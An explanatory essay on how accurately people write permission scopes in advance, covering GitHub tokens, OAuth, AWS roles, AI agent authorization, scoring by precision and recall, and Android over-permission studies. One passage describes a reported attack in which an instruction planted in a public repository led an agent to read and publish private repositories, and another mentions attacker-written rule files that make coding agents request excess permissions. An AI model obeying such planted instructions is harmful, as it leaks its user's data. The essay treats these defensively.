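# How well people can list in advance the permissions a new task will need

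## What a permission scope is and who writes it

Before a program, an employee or an AI system can work with somebody else's data, someone has to decide what it may access, usually by writing a list in advance. Computer systems have kept such lists since the shared mainframes of the 1960s, mostly for programs and jobs that their owners understood well. People still write the list first for AI agents, which now take on work that nobody has planned in detail.

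A developer who keeps a private project on GitHub, a website that hosts code, might want an AI agent to summarise the project's open issues, the bug reports and requests people have filed. The agent needs an access token, a string of characters that works like a password but has its own limits, and the developer has to choose those limits first. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes the form for doing this, which has fields for an expiry date, the repositories (project folders) the token should open, and the level of access to each of several dozen kinds of thing, such as issues, file contents, pull requests (proposed changes to the code), deployments and stored passwords.

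When GitHub (2022) introduced this type of token, it gave the example of one that can read issues but nothing else, not even the code. That token may be too narrow for the job, because one issue might consist only of the words "same crash as in the last pull request", and another might point to a line of code that the agent cannot open. The developer could instead use the older "classic" token, whose `repo` option gives access to all the data in every private repository that the developer can reach, with no time limit. The agent will then be able to read what it needs for the summary, but anyone who steals the token will have access to all of that data too.

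A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as reading issues or writing files. The scope is the set of permissions that a program, person or agent holds for some work. The needed set consists of the permissions that a given way of doing the job uses. An over-grant is a permission in the scope that the task does not need, and an under-grant is a permission that the task needs but the scope leaves out. One scope can have both faults. For example, an agent with write access to issues but no access to pull requests could close a bug report by mistake and still be unable to read the discussion that explains it.

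Scopes also differ in how long they last. A standing permission stays in force whether or not current work uses it. The developer may want one summary on one afternoon, but a classic token with no expiry date keeps working until somebody deletes it or GitHub removes it after a year without use.

The standard for a permission scope is the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles, writing that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. They added that programs with fewer privileges interact in fewer unintended ways, and that there are fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The principle assumes that the job is definite and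 that somebody knows what it requires, and it includes no method for finding the least set. Saltzer and Schroeder thought all eight principles served best as warnings.

Another of the eight, "fail-safe defaults", is that the system should refuse everything that nobody has expressly allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in the protection mechanism itself then tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly. In a mechanism built on exclusions, a mistake tends to let something through, which may never be noticed in normal use. Mistakes in the list have much the same effects. If the list grants too little, the work usually stops and somebody complains, but if it grants too much, nobody sees a difference until a thief or a bug makes use of the extra permission.

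### Scopes in three systems

On Android phones, the app's developer writes the scope before release, in a file called the manifest that ships inside the app. Each permission takes one line, so an app that uses the camera has a line naming `android.permission.CAMERA`. According to *Permissions on Android*, Google's guide for programmers, the phone grants low-risk permissions automatically at installation. For riskier ones, such as location or the microphone, the app must also show a runtime prompt, a request for approval that appears when the app is about to use the permission. The developer must still declare these permissions in the manifest, so the prompt postpones only the user's decision. The guide notes that on Android 5.1 and earlier, users approved permissions at installation.

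If the developer forgets a permission, the feature that depends on it fails. An older edition of the Android documentation, *System Permissions*, warns that the app often, but not always, receives an explicit security error. If the developer lists a permission the app doesn't need, the app runs the same. Finding the right list takes some work even for a finished program. A developer who uses a ready-made code library inherits whatever permissions the library requires. The permissions an app needs can also depend on the version of Android. In an example from Android Developers, an app that displays photos its user took inside the app needs a storage permission on older versions but not from Android 10 on.

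OAuth is the standard behind the screens where one online service asks for access to a person's account at another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer approves the request at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service an access token with its own lifetime and range of access, so the customer never gives the printing service a password. Three parties help set that range. The company that runs the server defines the available permissions, each a short string of text; the developer of the outside service picks from them; and the user agrees or refuses on a consent screen. The server may also grant less than the developer requested, but it must then report what it granted. OAuth programmers also call each single string a "scope",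 so a "scope" in Google's documentation is often closer to one permission.

At Google, the developer has to settle the list of scopes before launch. Google's *Sensitive scope verification* classifies some scope strings as sensitive, including those for reading calendar events and deleting a YouTube video. For each one, the developer must write a justification, explain why a narrower string would not do, record a video of the feature in use, and wait up to ten days for a review. Google advises developers to allow for that delay again whenever a new feature needs a new string. A request that exceeds the token's scope fails. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standard, has registered the error value "insufficient_scope" for this case, but it has no matching error for a scope that is too wide.

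In cloud computing, where companies rent servers and storage, the scope often belongs to a role. Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of a cloud service that controls who may do what, and *IAM roles*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, defines a role as an identity that has permissions but no single owner. An employee, a program or an outside auditor takes on the role, receives temporary credentials, and later drops it. Someone at the company that rents the account, typically an administrator or engineer, writes two documents for each role. The permissions policy lists the actions the role allows and the resources they apply to, and the trust policy lists who may take on the role. The credentials expire within hours, but the permissions are standing ones, because the role remains and anyone on the trust list can take it on again the next day.

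The cloud service refuses any action the policy does not allow. A sample policy in AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* allows every action in the access-management service whose name begins with "Get" or "List", apart from some reports. Under that policy, a request to create a new policy fails, although no line forbids it. A scope can also grow easily, because the asterisk after "Get" in the sample covers every action that starts that way, including ones the writer has never heard of.

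An administrator can edit a policy without releasing new software, so mistakes are easier to fix than in an Android app, and Amazon's advice relies on this. AWS's *Security best practices in IAM* recommends granting only the permissions a task requires, but allows for a team starting with broad permissions while it explores what the work needs. The team can later narrow them using a tool that drafts a policy from a log of what the role has done. Amazon also supplies ready-made policies for common uses, and warns that these may grant more than a particular customer needs because they have to serve all customers.

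### Why an agent's tasks vary more than an app's

A manifest is written for a finished program, but an AI agent chooses its steps as it runs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows the programmer Simon Willison in defining an agent as a large language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is an ordinary program with defined inputs, such as one that searches the web, writes a file or sends an email. In the paper's running example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The software around the model gathers the request, descriptions of the available tools, and any stored information about the user, such as where they live. The model responds with a tool call, such as a query to a weather service. The software runs the call, adds the result to the model's input, and has the model produce the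 next step, which might be writing the figures to a file. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the loop reaches a limit on the number of steps.

Nobody has written down beforehand which calls the agent's loop will make. Google tells app developers who are unsure which permissions their app requests to check its source code, but the agent's task has no such code to check.

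Written instructions do not determine in advance which tools an agent will use, either. Many agents use "skills", texts that describe how to do some kind of job. Pirch and colleagues point out that the model still picks its tools at run time, so the same skill can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. They nevertheless propose that skills could declare their permissions as phone apps do. They give the example of a weather skill, which should not need anyone's private email. The example is convincing, but ruling out email is much easier than listing everything a skill will use.

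Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, compare agents with service accounts, which companies set up for automated programs. A service account runs a stable program on resources that its owner knows in advance. An agent turns a goal into calls, chooses tools as it goes, lets what it reads affect what it does next, and may pass parts of the job to other agents. Its reach can also grow when somebody connects a new tool, even if its code stays the same. Surapani and colleagues conclude that standing permissions suit agents badly, because an agent does not know in advance which tools or objects a task will require. They argue this from how agents work, in a review of other research, and the argument applies much more to agents that get new requests than to those that repeat the same task. An agent that summarises the same repository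 every Monday is close to an ordinary program, and its owner could learn most of what it needs from a month of logs.

### Four ways to end up with a bad scope

Suppose the developer with the open issues gives up on the narrow token and gives the agent the classic one instead. An auditor who checks the account a month later will see a large over-grant, which four different histories could explain.

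The developer may not have known which permissions the task needed. GitHub's reference pages list the permissions for each operation, but some operations require several at once, others accept any one of several, and someone who has never used these operations has to look each one up. Better documentation can help in this case, and so can software that works out the required permissions from a program's code.

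The developer may also have known what the task needed but had no way to express it. GitHub's form has no entry for "issues opened since March" or for "pull requests that those issues mention". The narrow token does not work at all for some jobs, such as contributing to a public repository whose owner has not made the developer a member, so the developer has to use the classic token instead. OAuth has the same limitation. Surapani and colleagues observe that a string such as `files.read` cannot express the purpose of the task, which documents matter to it, or when access should end. Saltzer and Schroeder expected related errors wherever people have to restate their protection needs in a notation very different from the way they think about them.

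Someone who knows which permissions a task needs and can express them may still have no reason to limit the scope to those. Granting too little briefly interrupts the writer's work. Granting too much does harm later, if at all, and often to other people, such as the users of an app. AWS says its customers report that administrators may grant broad access when teams and projects are just getting started, to encourage innovation. Google's review adds work for developers who request broad access, which ought to help, although a developer who dreads a second review might also ask for more the first time.

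Sometimes nobody could have written the right list in advance, because the steps were not yet knowable. Whether the agent has to read the code depends on what is in the issues, and the developer wanted a summary because he or she had not read them. A better manual, more specific permission options or a more conscientious developer would not help. Either the scope includes permissions that the task may never use, or someone has to change it during the work. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder thought it relatively easy to design a system that expresses a fixed intention about who may access what, but warned that letting running programs request changes to it adds a great deal of complexity.

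## How to score a list of permissions written in advance

An auditor who finds the classic token on the developer's account can see that it is too wide. Saying how much too wide, or comparing it with the token another developer chose, takes a measure. Call the scope G and the needed set N. The over-grants are then G − N, meaning whatever is in G but not in N, and the under-grants are N − G. Two ratios turn these into scores:

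precision = |G ∩ N| / |G|

recall = |G ∩ N| / |N|

G ∩ N is the set of permissions in both G and N, and the bars mean "the number of permissions in". Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, and over-grants lower it. Recall is the share of needed permissions that the scope granted, and under-grants lower it. Neither measure is much use alone, since granting everything gives perfect recall.

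Both ratios come from the study of prediction. They suit access control because it "can be viewed as a prediction problem", as Sanders and Yue (2019) write in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*. Each line of a policy is a prediction that somebody will need a certain operation on a certain resource.

### Scoring the repository token

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give figures for a case very like the developer's. A coding assistant connected to GitHub with a classic token and the `repo` option can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs two tools, both read-only. If each tool counts as one permission, precision is about 5% (2/40) and recall is 100%.

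The user's next task in their example is to fix a failing build, which needs write access to the code. Suppose the agent uses four tools, one each to read the build log, read the code, change the code and open a pull request. The table compares the classic token, a token for the 24 or so tools that cannot write, and a token for only the two tools the summary needs.

| Token | Tools | Summary: precision | Summary: recall | Build fix: precision | Build fix: recall |
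|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 40 | 5% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Read-only | 24 | 8% | 100% | 8% | 50% |
| Issues only | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The issues-only token is perfect for one task and useless for the next, so a score applies only to a particular scope and task together. The read-only token's 50% recall also overstates how useful it is, because the agent could work out why the build fails but could not deliver the fix.

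The scores also depend on what counts as one permission. In a worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, the classic token gives access to all 50 repositories the user can reach. If each tool counts once per repository, the token carries roughly 2,000 permissions and its precision for the summary drops to 0.1%. Plain counts also give a mistake about reading a label the same weight as one about overwriting code. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for a read, 3 for a write and 9 for an administrative change. With 24 reads and 16 writes, the token's total weight is 72, of which the summary needs 2, or about 3%.

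Precision stops being informative in very large systems, because the number of over-grants depends on how many permissions exist, while the number of needed permissions depends on how much people did. Sanders and Yue tested rules that combine attributes such as the user, the operation and the location, and one of their test settings had 510 million valid combinations. They used the false positive rate instead of precision, which divides the over-grants by all the permissions that nobody needed. This rate can be low even when a policy grants many unneeded permissions. For example, a policy with a million surplus combinations out of 510 million would have a false positive rate of only 0.2%.

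### How small omissions compound

Most tasks need every permission in N, so a writer who is nearly always right about single permissions can still fail often. Suppose a task needs 20 permissions and the writer lists each one with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that the list covers all 20 is 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so about a third of such tasks hit a refusal even though average recall is 98%. With 50 needed permissions, the chance of full coverage is 36%. To cover all 20 permissions in 95% of tasks, the writer would have to list each one with a probability of about 99.7%.

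Recall can make these failures even harder to see when it counts each use of a permission. In Sanders and Yue's scoring, a permission used a thousand times weighs a thousand times as much as one used once. An agent that makes 9,999 permitted file reads and is then denied permission to publish the result has a recall of 99.99%.

This calculation assumes that the writer remembers or forgets each permission independently, which is its weak point. Tasks tend to need permissions in groups, and Google uses this pattern to suggest tighter roles to its cloud customers. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, if many users who needed permissions A and B also needed C, the model will suggest C for the next user of A and B. People probably forget permissions in groups too. A developer who does not know that the build downloads packages from a private server will leave out every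 permission for that server. If the 20 permissions fall into five groups of four, and the writer remembers or forgets each group as a whole, the chance of full coverage rises to about 90%.

If omissions cluster, the chance of a complete list can rise to 98% at most, when the writer remembers or forgets all 20 permissions together. It cannot fall below 60%, because 20 omissions with a 2% chance each add up to at most a 40% chance that something is missing. The independent case is therefore close to the worst case at 98% accuracy. For unfamiliar work, the 98% is more doubtful than the assumption of independence, because a writer who has never done the job may miss whole steps of it.

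### When a broad scope is a sensible hedge

A writer who fears these refusals can add permissions that the task will probably not use. Whether that makes sense depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the chance that the task will need a particular permission, C_over the writer's cost if the permission turns out to be an over-grant, and C_under the writer's cost if it turns out to be an under-grant. Granting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over, and leaving it out has an expected cost of p × C_under. Granting is cheaper when

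(1 − p) × C_over < p × C_under

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If a blocked task is 50 times as bad for the writer as an over-grant, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The writer should then include a permission even if the task has only a 2.5% chance of needing it.

If a developer does not know what the agent will have to do, and each of the 40 tools has a 5% chance of being needed, the task will need two tools on average. Every tool clears the 2% threshold, so the developer grants all 40 and gets an expected precision of about 5%, the same as the classic token, without making any forecasting error. For someone who has done this job every week and knows which two tools it takes, the other 38 have a chance near zero, and the same threshold yields a list of two. Low precision can therefore come from accurate uncertainty about the task as well as from ignorance of the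 system. An auditor can't tell which from the score alone and would have to ask the writer how likely each permission had seemed.

*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this kind of hedge. Emma, an invented instructor, is setting up cloud storage where teaching assistants will download and grade student work, and she plans a rehearsal before term. She does not yet know the folder's name, which encryption key the system will use, or the range of network addresses her assistants will connect from, so she uses wildcards for all three. The excess permissions do little harm during a rehearsal, but once real submissions arrive, an assistant could overwrite one by accident. Emma wants to tighten the policy before then.

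C_over also grows with time. Sanders and Yue point out that the risk from an unnecessary privilege accumulates for as long as it exists, so a token that expires tonight justifies a longer list than one with no expiry date. Their earlier paper, *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (2018), treats all such policies as imperfect and weighs the risk of over-privilege against the effort of correcting under-privilege. The threshold is 50% when C_over and C_under are equal, and it rises if corrections are quick, because C_under is then small.

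The rule counts only harm to the writer, which creates the incentive problem. Suppose an over-grant does ten times as much harm to everyone together as to the writer alone, because most of the harm would fall on an app's users. The threshold for everyone together is then 10/60, or about 17%. The writer therefore has good reason to include permissions with a 2% to 17% chance of being needed, though everybody else would prefer to leave them out.

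The rule also judges one permission at a time, although some are dangerous mainly in combination. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The attack required the same scope to include untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. The risk of adding any one of these therefore depends on whether the scope already has the other two. Under-grants interact too, because adding one essential permission may not let the task succeed if another is still missing.

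### Three ways to establish the needed set

All of these scores require N, which nobody observes directly. Researchers infer it from code, logs or reviewers' judgement, and each method has its own bias.

Analysing code means finding every protected call that a program can make and looking up the permission each call requires. This includes calls in branches that no user reaches, so it tends to overstate N and make a scope look tighter than it is. It can also miss calls whose names the program assembles while running. The lookup is difficult too. *Least Privilege Calls to Amazon Web Services* describes Amazon's documentation as inadequate for finding what a single call requires, and works out the required permissions for 707 methods in five services. For an agent, code analysis mostly yields a list of the tools it could call, which is all 40 in the GitHub example.

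Experiments can replace some of the analysis. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the rule files that coding agents read to learn a project's conventions, because an attacker can use such a file to make an agent ask for excessive permissions. Its software removes one requested permission at a time and runs the same task with and without it. It detected all 314 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless rules. But if either of two permissions is enough for the task, removing just one never makes the task fail, so both look unnecessary even though the task needs one of them.

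Usage logs are the usual source for cloud roles. D'Antoni and colleagues built a tool on the assumption that a policy should allow only what people did while the application was running. Applied literally, this would block a student who hands in a file with a new name, so the tool keeps the structure of the original policy and narrows it only in limited ways, for example from every file in the store to every file in one term's folder. The refined policies allowed all the requests the researchers had held back for testing. That is good evidence for an application that keeps doing the same things, but the test does not cover a new task because the held-back requests came from the same kind of activity as the rest.

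Short logs understate N. Google's recommendations use at most 90 days of data, and a permission that someone uses on one day a year is missing from about three quarters of all 90-day periods. Even several years of logs may not include restoring a backup after a disaster. A permission unused for 90 days may therefore still be needed, so Google Cloud uses a model to identify unused permissions that a person is still likely to need.

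Sanders and Yue studied 16 months of logs from 38 people at a software company whose policy allowed every action. The average active user performed about 66 distinct actions in the first month and 63 in the last, but 168 over the whole period. The groups of active users differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but one month of logs evidently covers well under half of the actions people eventually perform. The researchers excluded automated accounts as too easy because they behaved so consistently. An agent that takes new requests every day probably behaves more like the people than like those accounts.

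Logs can overstate N as well. Google Cloud counts a permission as used if someone merely tests whether they have it, and AWS includes refused attempts in its record of when an identity last accessed a service. Logs also include access that was used but not needed. If an agent used a write tool when a read tool would have been enough, N includes the write permission. The AWS record can understate N too, because it omits some actions, including `iam:PassRole`, so an administrator who relied on it alone could remove a permission that is in daily use.

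Human labelling does not depend on past use. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, built a benchmark of 120 command-line tasks with human-reviewed permission labels and programs that check whether the task succeeds. According to Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, the annotators of another benchmark, FORTIS, agreed on 193 of 200 sampled labels. They disagreed mainly over whether one broad tool or several narrow ones was the true minimum.

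That agreement is partly due to the choice of tasks. FORTIS built each task to have a single least-privileged answer, and ToolPrivBench, a similar benchmark, discarded cases where the difference in privilege was ambiguous. Reviewers also tend to label permissions according to the solution they have in mind. Their labels can be sound for a benchmark and still make real tasks look more definite than they are.

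The scoring method affects what a published figure means. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) reports that 47.7% of 789 cloud applications had excess permissions, meaning at least one over-grant. This percentage cannot be compared with a precision score, and it does not measure under-grants.

### Why the needed set belongs to a plan

So far N has been the set of permissions the task needs, which is a simplification because different ways of doing a task can need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant preparing a report from approved records. It can process the records on the user's own system, or it can retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Suppose both routes produce a good enough report. The outside route needs permission to disclose data to another company. If it also needs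 every other permission in a scope written for it, that scope would score 100% on precision, even though the user could have had the report without the disclosure.

Zhou and Zhang write A(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires. The agent should look for a plan that meets the required quality and needs only permissions already in the scope G, so that A(π) ⊆ G. If it finds none, it can ask for a specific extension to the scope or offer a reduced result. They argue that an evaluation which fixes the plan beforehand measures only how well the scope fits that plan, not whether a less intrusive plan would have worked. *Permission Denied* (2026) accounts for this by trying to write a compliant solution when a strict policy breaks the benchmark's own.

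A list that lacks a permission needed for one plan does not block the task if it allows another adequate plan. A fair scorer would therefore record an under-grant only when the list allows no adequate plan, and would measure over-grants against whichever allowed, adequate plan needs the least access.

Even when the plan is fixed, a task sometimes has no single smallest set of permissions. Services often offer permissions in bundles, as with OAuth strings, and two bundles can each cover the task while neither contains the other. In the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, Xu found no unique smallest grant for 30–33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these rates don't measure how often the problem arises in the jobs people give to agents.

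One of the Google cases is reading the description of a project in BigQuery, a database service. Either of two strings is enough. The string `bigquery` allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something. The string `cloud-platform.read-only` allows 565 operations across many more services, but only 61 of those operations change something. Someone worried about damage would choose `cloud-platform.read-only`, while someone worried about the amount of data exposed would choose `bigquery`. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

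An agent picks its route as it runs, so the writer of its scope has to predict both that route and the permissions it will need. The scope can also influence which route the agent picks. An agent fixing the build with the classic token might push a change straight to the main code, but if its token only let it propose changes, it would have to open a pull request and wait for a person to accept it.

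## How well Android developers list what their own code needs

An Android developer has an easier problem than someone who sets limits for an AI agent, because the developer can read and run the finished program. The developer mainly has to work out which permission each part of the program requires. Mistakes in these lists give some idea of how often people go wrong even when they don't have to predict the work.

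### How Stowaway checked the lists

Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, compared the permissions that apps requested with those their code could use. They first had to find out which permission each operation required, because the official documentation for Android 2.2 listed requirements for only 78 methods, the named operations that an app's code can call. They found 1,259 methods that checked for a permission. Six of the 78 documented entries did not match what Android did, and one of those six named a permission that doesn't exist. Five of the apps in the study requested that permission.

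To build their own map, the researchers changed Android so that it recorded every permission check, then ran as many methods as they could. A test generator called Randoop, which feeds the output of one method into others that accept it, ran 60% of them. For methods that need particular inputs or a particular order, the team wrote a second generator whose tests they could edit by hand. Together, the two generators covered 85% of the methods, including nearly all of those in any class (a group of related methods) where a permission check had turned up. The researchers then ran the tests with and without each permission to confirm which ones the methods needed.

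Stowaway, the tool they built on this map, takes apart a compiled app and looks for protected method calls, protected data such as the contact list, and system messages that require a permission. It lists every permission these could require and counts any other permission in the manifest as an over-grant.

The team downloaded 964 apps in October 2010, most of them the most popular free ones, and set 24 aside for developing the tool. They picked 40 of the remaining 940 at random to check by hand. Stowaway had flagged 42 permissions as unnecessary in 18 of those apps. Three of the 42 were in fact necessary, so 7% of the tool's warnings were false positives. That left 17 of the 40 apps with permissions they didn't need.

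Stowaway flagged 323 of the other 900 apps, or 35.8%. Excluding the 105 apps that built method names at runtime in ways the tool could not resolve lowers the share to 32.7%. If 7% of the remaining warnings were wrong, the share would be about 30%. The hand-checked sample had a higher rate, 42.5%, but it included only 40 apps, so the difference could easily be chance.

Of the over-granted apps whose calls the tool could fully resolve, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to request the right permissions and sometimes failing. An app that needs nine permissions and declares ten has a precision of 90%, compared with about 5% for the classic GitHub token on the issue summary.

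Stowaway can miss unneeded permissions, however, because it counts calls in code that never runs and, if an app opens a protected database, treats every permission for that database as potentially needed. It also doesn't check whether the code serves the app's purpose. If an advertising library inside a flashlight app reads the phone's location, the location permission counts as needed, although few users would agree. The one-third figure therefore covers only mistakes in listing what the code needs, not code that collects more than the app's purpose requires.

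### Where the extra permissions came from

On Android, one app can use another to do a task. A shopping app that needs a photo can open the phone's camera app to take it, and only the camera app needs the camera permission. Many developers requested the permission anyway. Felt and colleagues found that 81% of the apps with an unnecessary camera permission opened the camera app this way, and 82% of those with an unnecessary internet permission opened a page in the phone's browser. These developers knew what their feature did, but not which program Android would check. Someone writing a scope for an agent that passes work to other tools could easily make the same mistake.

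Developers also confused permissions with similar names. Android has separate permissions for checking the state of the network and the state of the Wi-Fi connection, and developers often requested both. Among apps that requested the Wi-Fi permission without needing it, 71% did need the network permission. Some developers requested permission to change the phone's settings when their apps only read them, apparently because the same class contains methods for reading and changing them.

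Other errors came from incorrect online advice, deprecated permissions and permissions left over from testing. The third-highest Google search result for one Wi-Fi message contained the false claim that apps needed a permission to receive it, and one of the 40 hand-checked apps requested that permission unnecessarily. About 8% of over-granted apps requested location permissions that Google had deprecated in 2008. Another 5% had kept a permission for faking the phone's location, which developers normally use only in testing.

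Felt and colleagues inferred these causes from the apps. For *Stuck in the Permissions With You*, Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid (2023) instead interviewed 19 developers, recruiting most of them through freelancing sites. Some still confused the network and Wi-Fi permissions. Others could not tell which of several similar permissions a feature needed, so they included all of them to prevent crashes. Several reused code from earlier projects or copied it from the web. The group is too small to show how common each habit is.

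Some unneeded permissions also came from libraries. One interviewee learned from a Google Play warning that an app was requesting permissions the developer had never added. The permissions came from a library, which still worked after the developer removed them. Google's *Helping Developers with Permission Requests* (2020) reminds developers that they don't have to include every permission their libraries request.

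Stevens, Ganz and colleagues (2013), in *Asking for (and about) Permissions Used by Android Apps*, tested whether some permissions are confusing by design. They ran Stowaway on 10,300 free apps from Google Play and several other stores, and found over-grants in 44%, or 39% after they excluded permissions missing from the tool's map. They then counted, for each of 94 permissions, how many methods it controls and how many other permissions apply to the same classes. They called the second number "interference" and expected more unnecessary requests for permissions with high interference, but found almost no correlation (−0.04).

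This result conflicts with the earlier study less than it appears to. The interference score counts shared classes, so it would miss confusion between the network and Wi-Fi permissions, which apply to different classes. The camera permission scored only 1, against an average of about 8, yet 260 of its 1,244 requests were unnecessary. Developers who request it because their app opens the camera app are confused about which app uses the camera, and the score can't detect that either.

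Requests for popular permissions were less likely to be unnecessary. On the trend that Stevens and colleagues fitted, a permission ten times as popular as another had only about four times as many unnecessary requests. For the internet permission, 193 of 9,789 requests were unnecessary. Developers may have learned to handle common permissions, which also come up more often on the programming forum Stack Overflow. But nearly every app uses the internet, so even a careless request for that permission will usually be right. Either way, a developer is more likely to be wrong about a rare permission, and unfamiliar work may well involve more rare permissions.

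### Why missing permissions get fixed and extra ones stay

A missing permission usually crashes the app, so a tester or user soon notices it, while an extra one causes no failure. Stevens and colleagues suggest that developers also request more permissions than they need because they fear crashes after release.

In *Permission Issues in Open-source Android Apps* (2019), Scoccia, Peruma and colleagues looked for both kinds of fault in the histories of 574 apps. They ran a tool called M-Perm on 502,907 commits, or saved changes. At some point, 387 of the apps had an over-grant and 82 had an under-grant. The table covers only the faults that developers eventually fixed.

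| Days until fixed | Over-grants | Under-grants |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 6 | 5 |
| Mean | 188 | 45 |
| Longest | 2,784 | 1,066 |

Half of the over-grants disappeared within about a week, much like the under-grants. Some of these short-lived faults may be unfinished work, where a developer saved the new manifest a few days before the code that uses it. The large difference in the means comes from a minority of over-grants that stayed for months or years. Faults that nobody fixed are missing from the table. If more of those are over-grants, as seems likely, the real difference is larger. M-Perm's accuracy is also uncertain. It made no errors on small test apps, but the researchers had written those apps themselves.

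Experience with a project did not seem to help much. Newcomers, defined as people with at most three commits, did not introduce significantly more permission faults per commit than regular contributors.

Some missing permissions remain after release without harming anyone. *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) reports an average of nearly eight "ghost" permissions per app, which the code refers to but the manifest omits, often because of libraries. A library may contain code for features that the app never uses. An automatic comparison of code and manifest would count these ghost permissions as under-grants, even though the app's own features may work.

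Permission lists also grow as apps age. Wei, Gomez and colleagues (2012), in *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, examined 1,703 versions of 237 popular apps, each with a history of at least three years. Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times, and less than 2% of these edits were due to changes in Android. According to Stowaway, 19.6% of the apps started during the period to request permissions they didn't need, another 25.2% did so throughout, and 11.6% went from an excessive list to a correct one. A few apps switched back and forth between excessive and correct lists, which Wei and colleagues read as a sign of confusion.

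Stowaway itself may account for part of that increase. It treats any permission missing from its map as unnecessary, and Felt and colleagues built that map for Android 2.2. One of the permissions that newly over-granted apps most often added was for near-field communication, the short-range radio used in contactless payments. Google introduced that permission in Android 2.3, so if Wei and colleagues used the original map, Stowaway would have flagged every app that requested it, including those that needed it.

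The developers whom Tahaei and colleagues interviewed rarely removed permissions. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) points to the effort required, because developers must find where the app uses each permission while under pressure to release new features. Removing one by mistake can also crash a working app.

### Requesting permissions for features not yet built

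Some developers request permissions that their app doesn't need yet but may need later. On early versions of Android, an app could update automatically, but the user had to approve any update that requested more permissions. Felt and colleagues noted that this gave developers a reason to ask for too much at the start. Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps*, write that most developers habitually requested extra permissions in their first releases so that later ones could use them without asking again.

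The developer of a note-taking app might add voice memos next year. Requesting the microphone permission now takes one line in the manifest. If the developer requested it later, some users would ignore or refuse the update and stay on the old version, perhaps permanently. Even a 10% chance of building the feature could justify adding the line now, for the developer. Developers can therefore benefit from requesting permissions early even if they forecast badly, so the popularity of the practice is not evidence that their forecasts are accurate.

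To measure the accuracy of these early requests, someone would have to check whether a later version of the app used each one. The figures from Wei and colleagues give a rough idea of the opposite error, which is leaving out permissions that are wanted later. The apps they studied date from the years when the update rule was in force, and developers still added 857 permissions to 237 apps, or about 3.6 per app. Two thirds of the increases included at least one permission that Android classed as dangerous, such as access to location or contacts. Some of the additions were unnecessary, and some developers may have chosen not to ask early. Even so, many first lists lacked permissions that the same developers wanted within a few years, although they had good reason to include anything they could foresee.

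Android 6, released in 2015, weakened that reason. It introduced runtime prompts and sorted the riskier permissions into groups, such as contacts or text messages. Once a user has approved one permission in a group, later versions of the app can add others from the same group without asking. Calciati and colleagues found that about 17% of apps in a representative store had gained at least one permission this way, and that apps used just over 56% of the permissions they gained. The rest apparently went unused, even though developers could have waited to add each permission until they needed it. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) reports the same 17% share among 2.2 million apps with more than one version, and the mechanism still works in Android 16.

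### What recent apps request

Liao and Xing (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, analysed 9,875 apps with at least 10 million downloads. They found unused permissions in 19.77% of the apps, 3,497 cases in total, or about 1.8 per affected app. In 7.56% of the apps, the code requested a permission too early, sometimes for a function that was only anticipated. The 19.77% is well below the one-third from 2011, but the newer study used a different method and far more popular apps, so the difference doesn't establish that developers have improved.

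Shopping apps look much worse. The American ones in *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* declared about 20 permissions on average and used about 7, a precision of roughly 35%. If those counts are right, the 2011 finding that apps with extra permissions usually have only one or two does not hold for shopping apps. Ghost permissions in the same apps suggest heavy use of libraries, which might also explain some of the excess.

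An app's permission list can grow because the app gains features, not only because its developer makes errors. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (2025) covers 5,028 apps from 2019 to 2023 and finds that harmless apps requested more permissions over time while malicious ones requested fewer. It attributes the decline to malware writers trying to avoid detection. The study counts requests without checking whether the code needed them, so a short list could come from a careful developer or from a malware writer avoiding detection.

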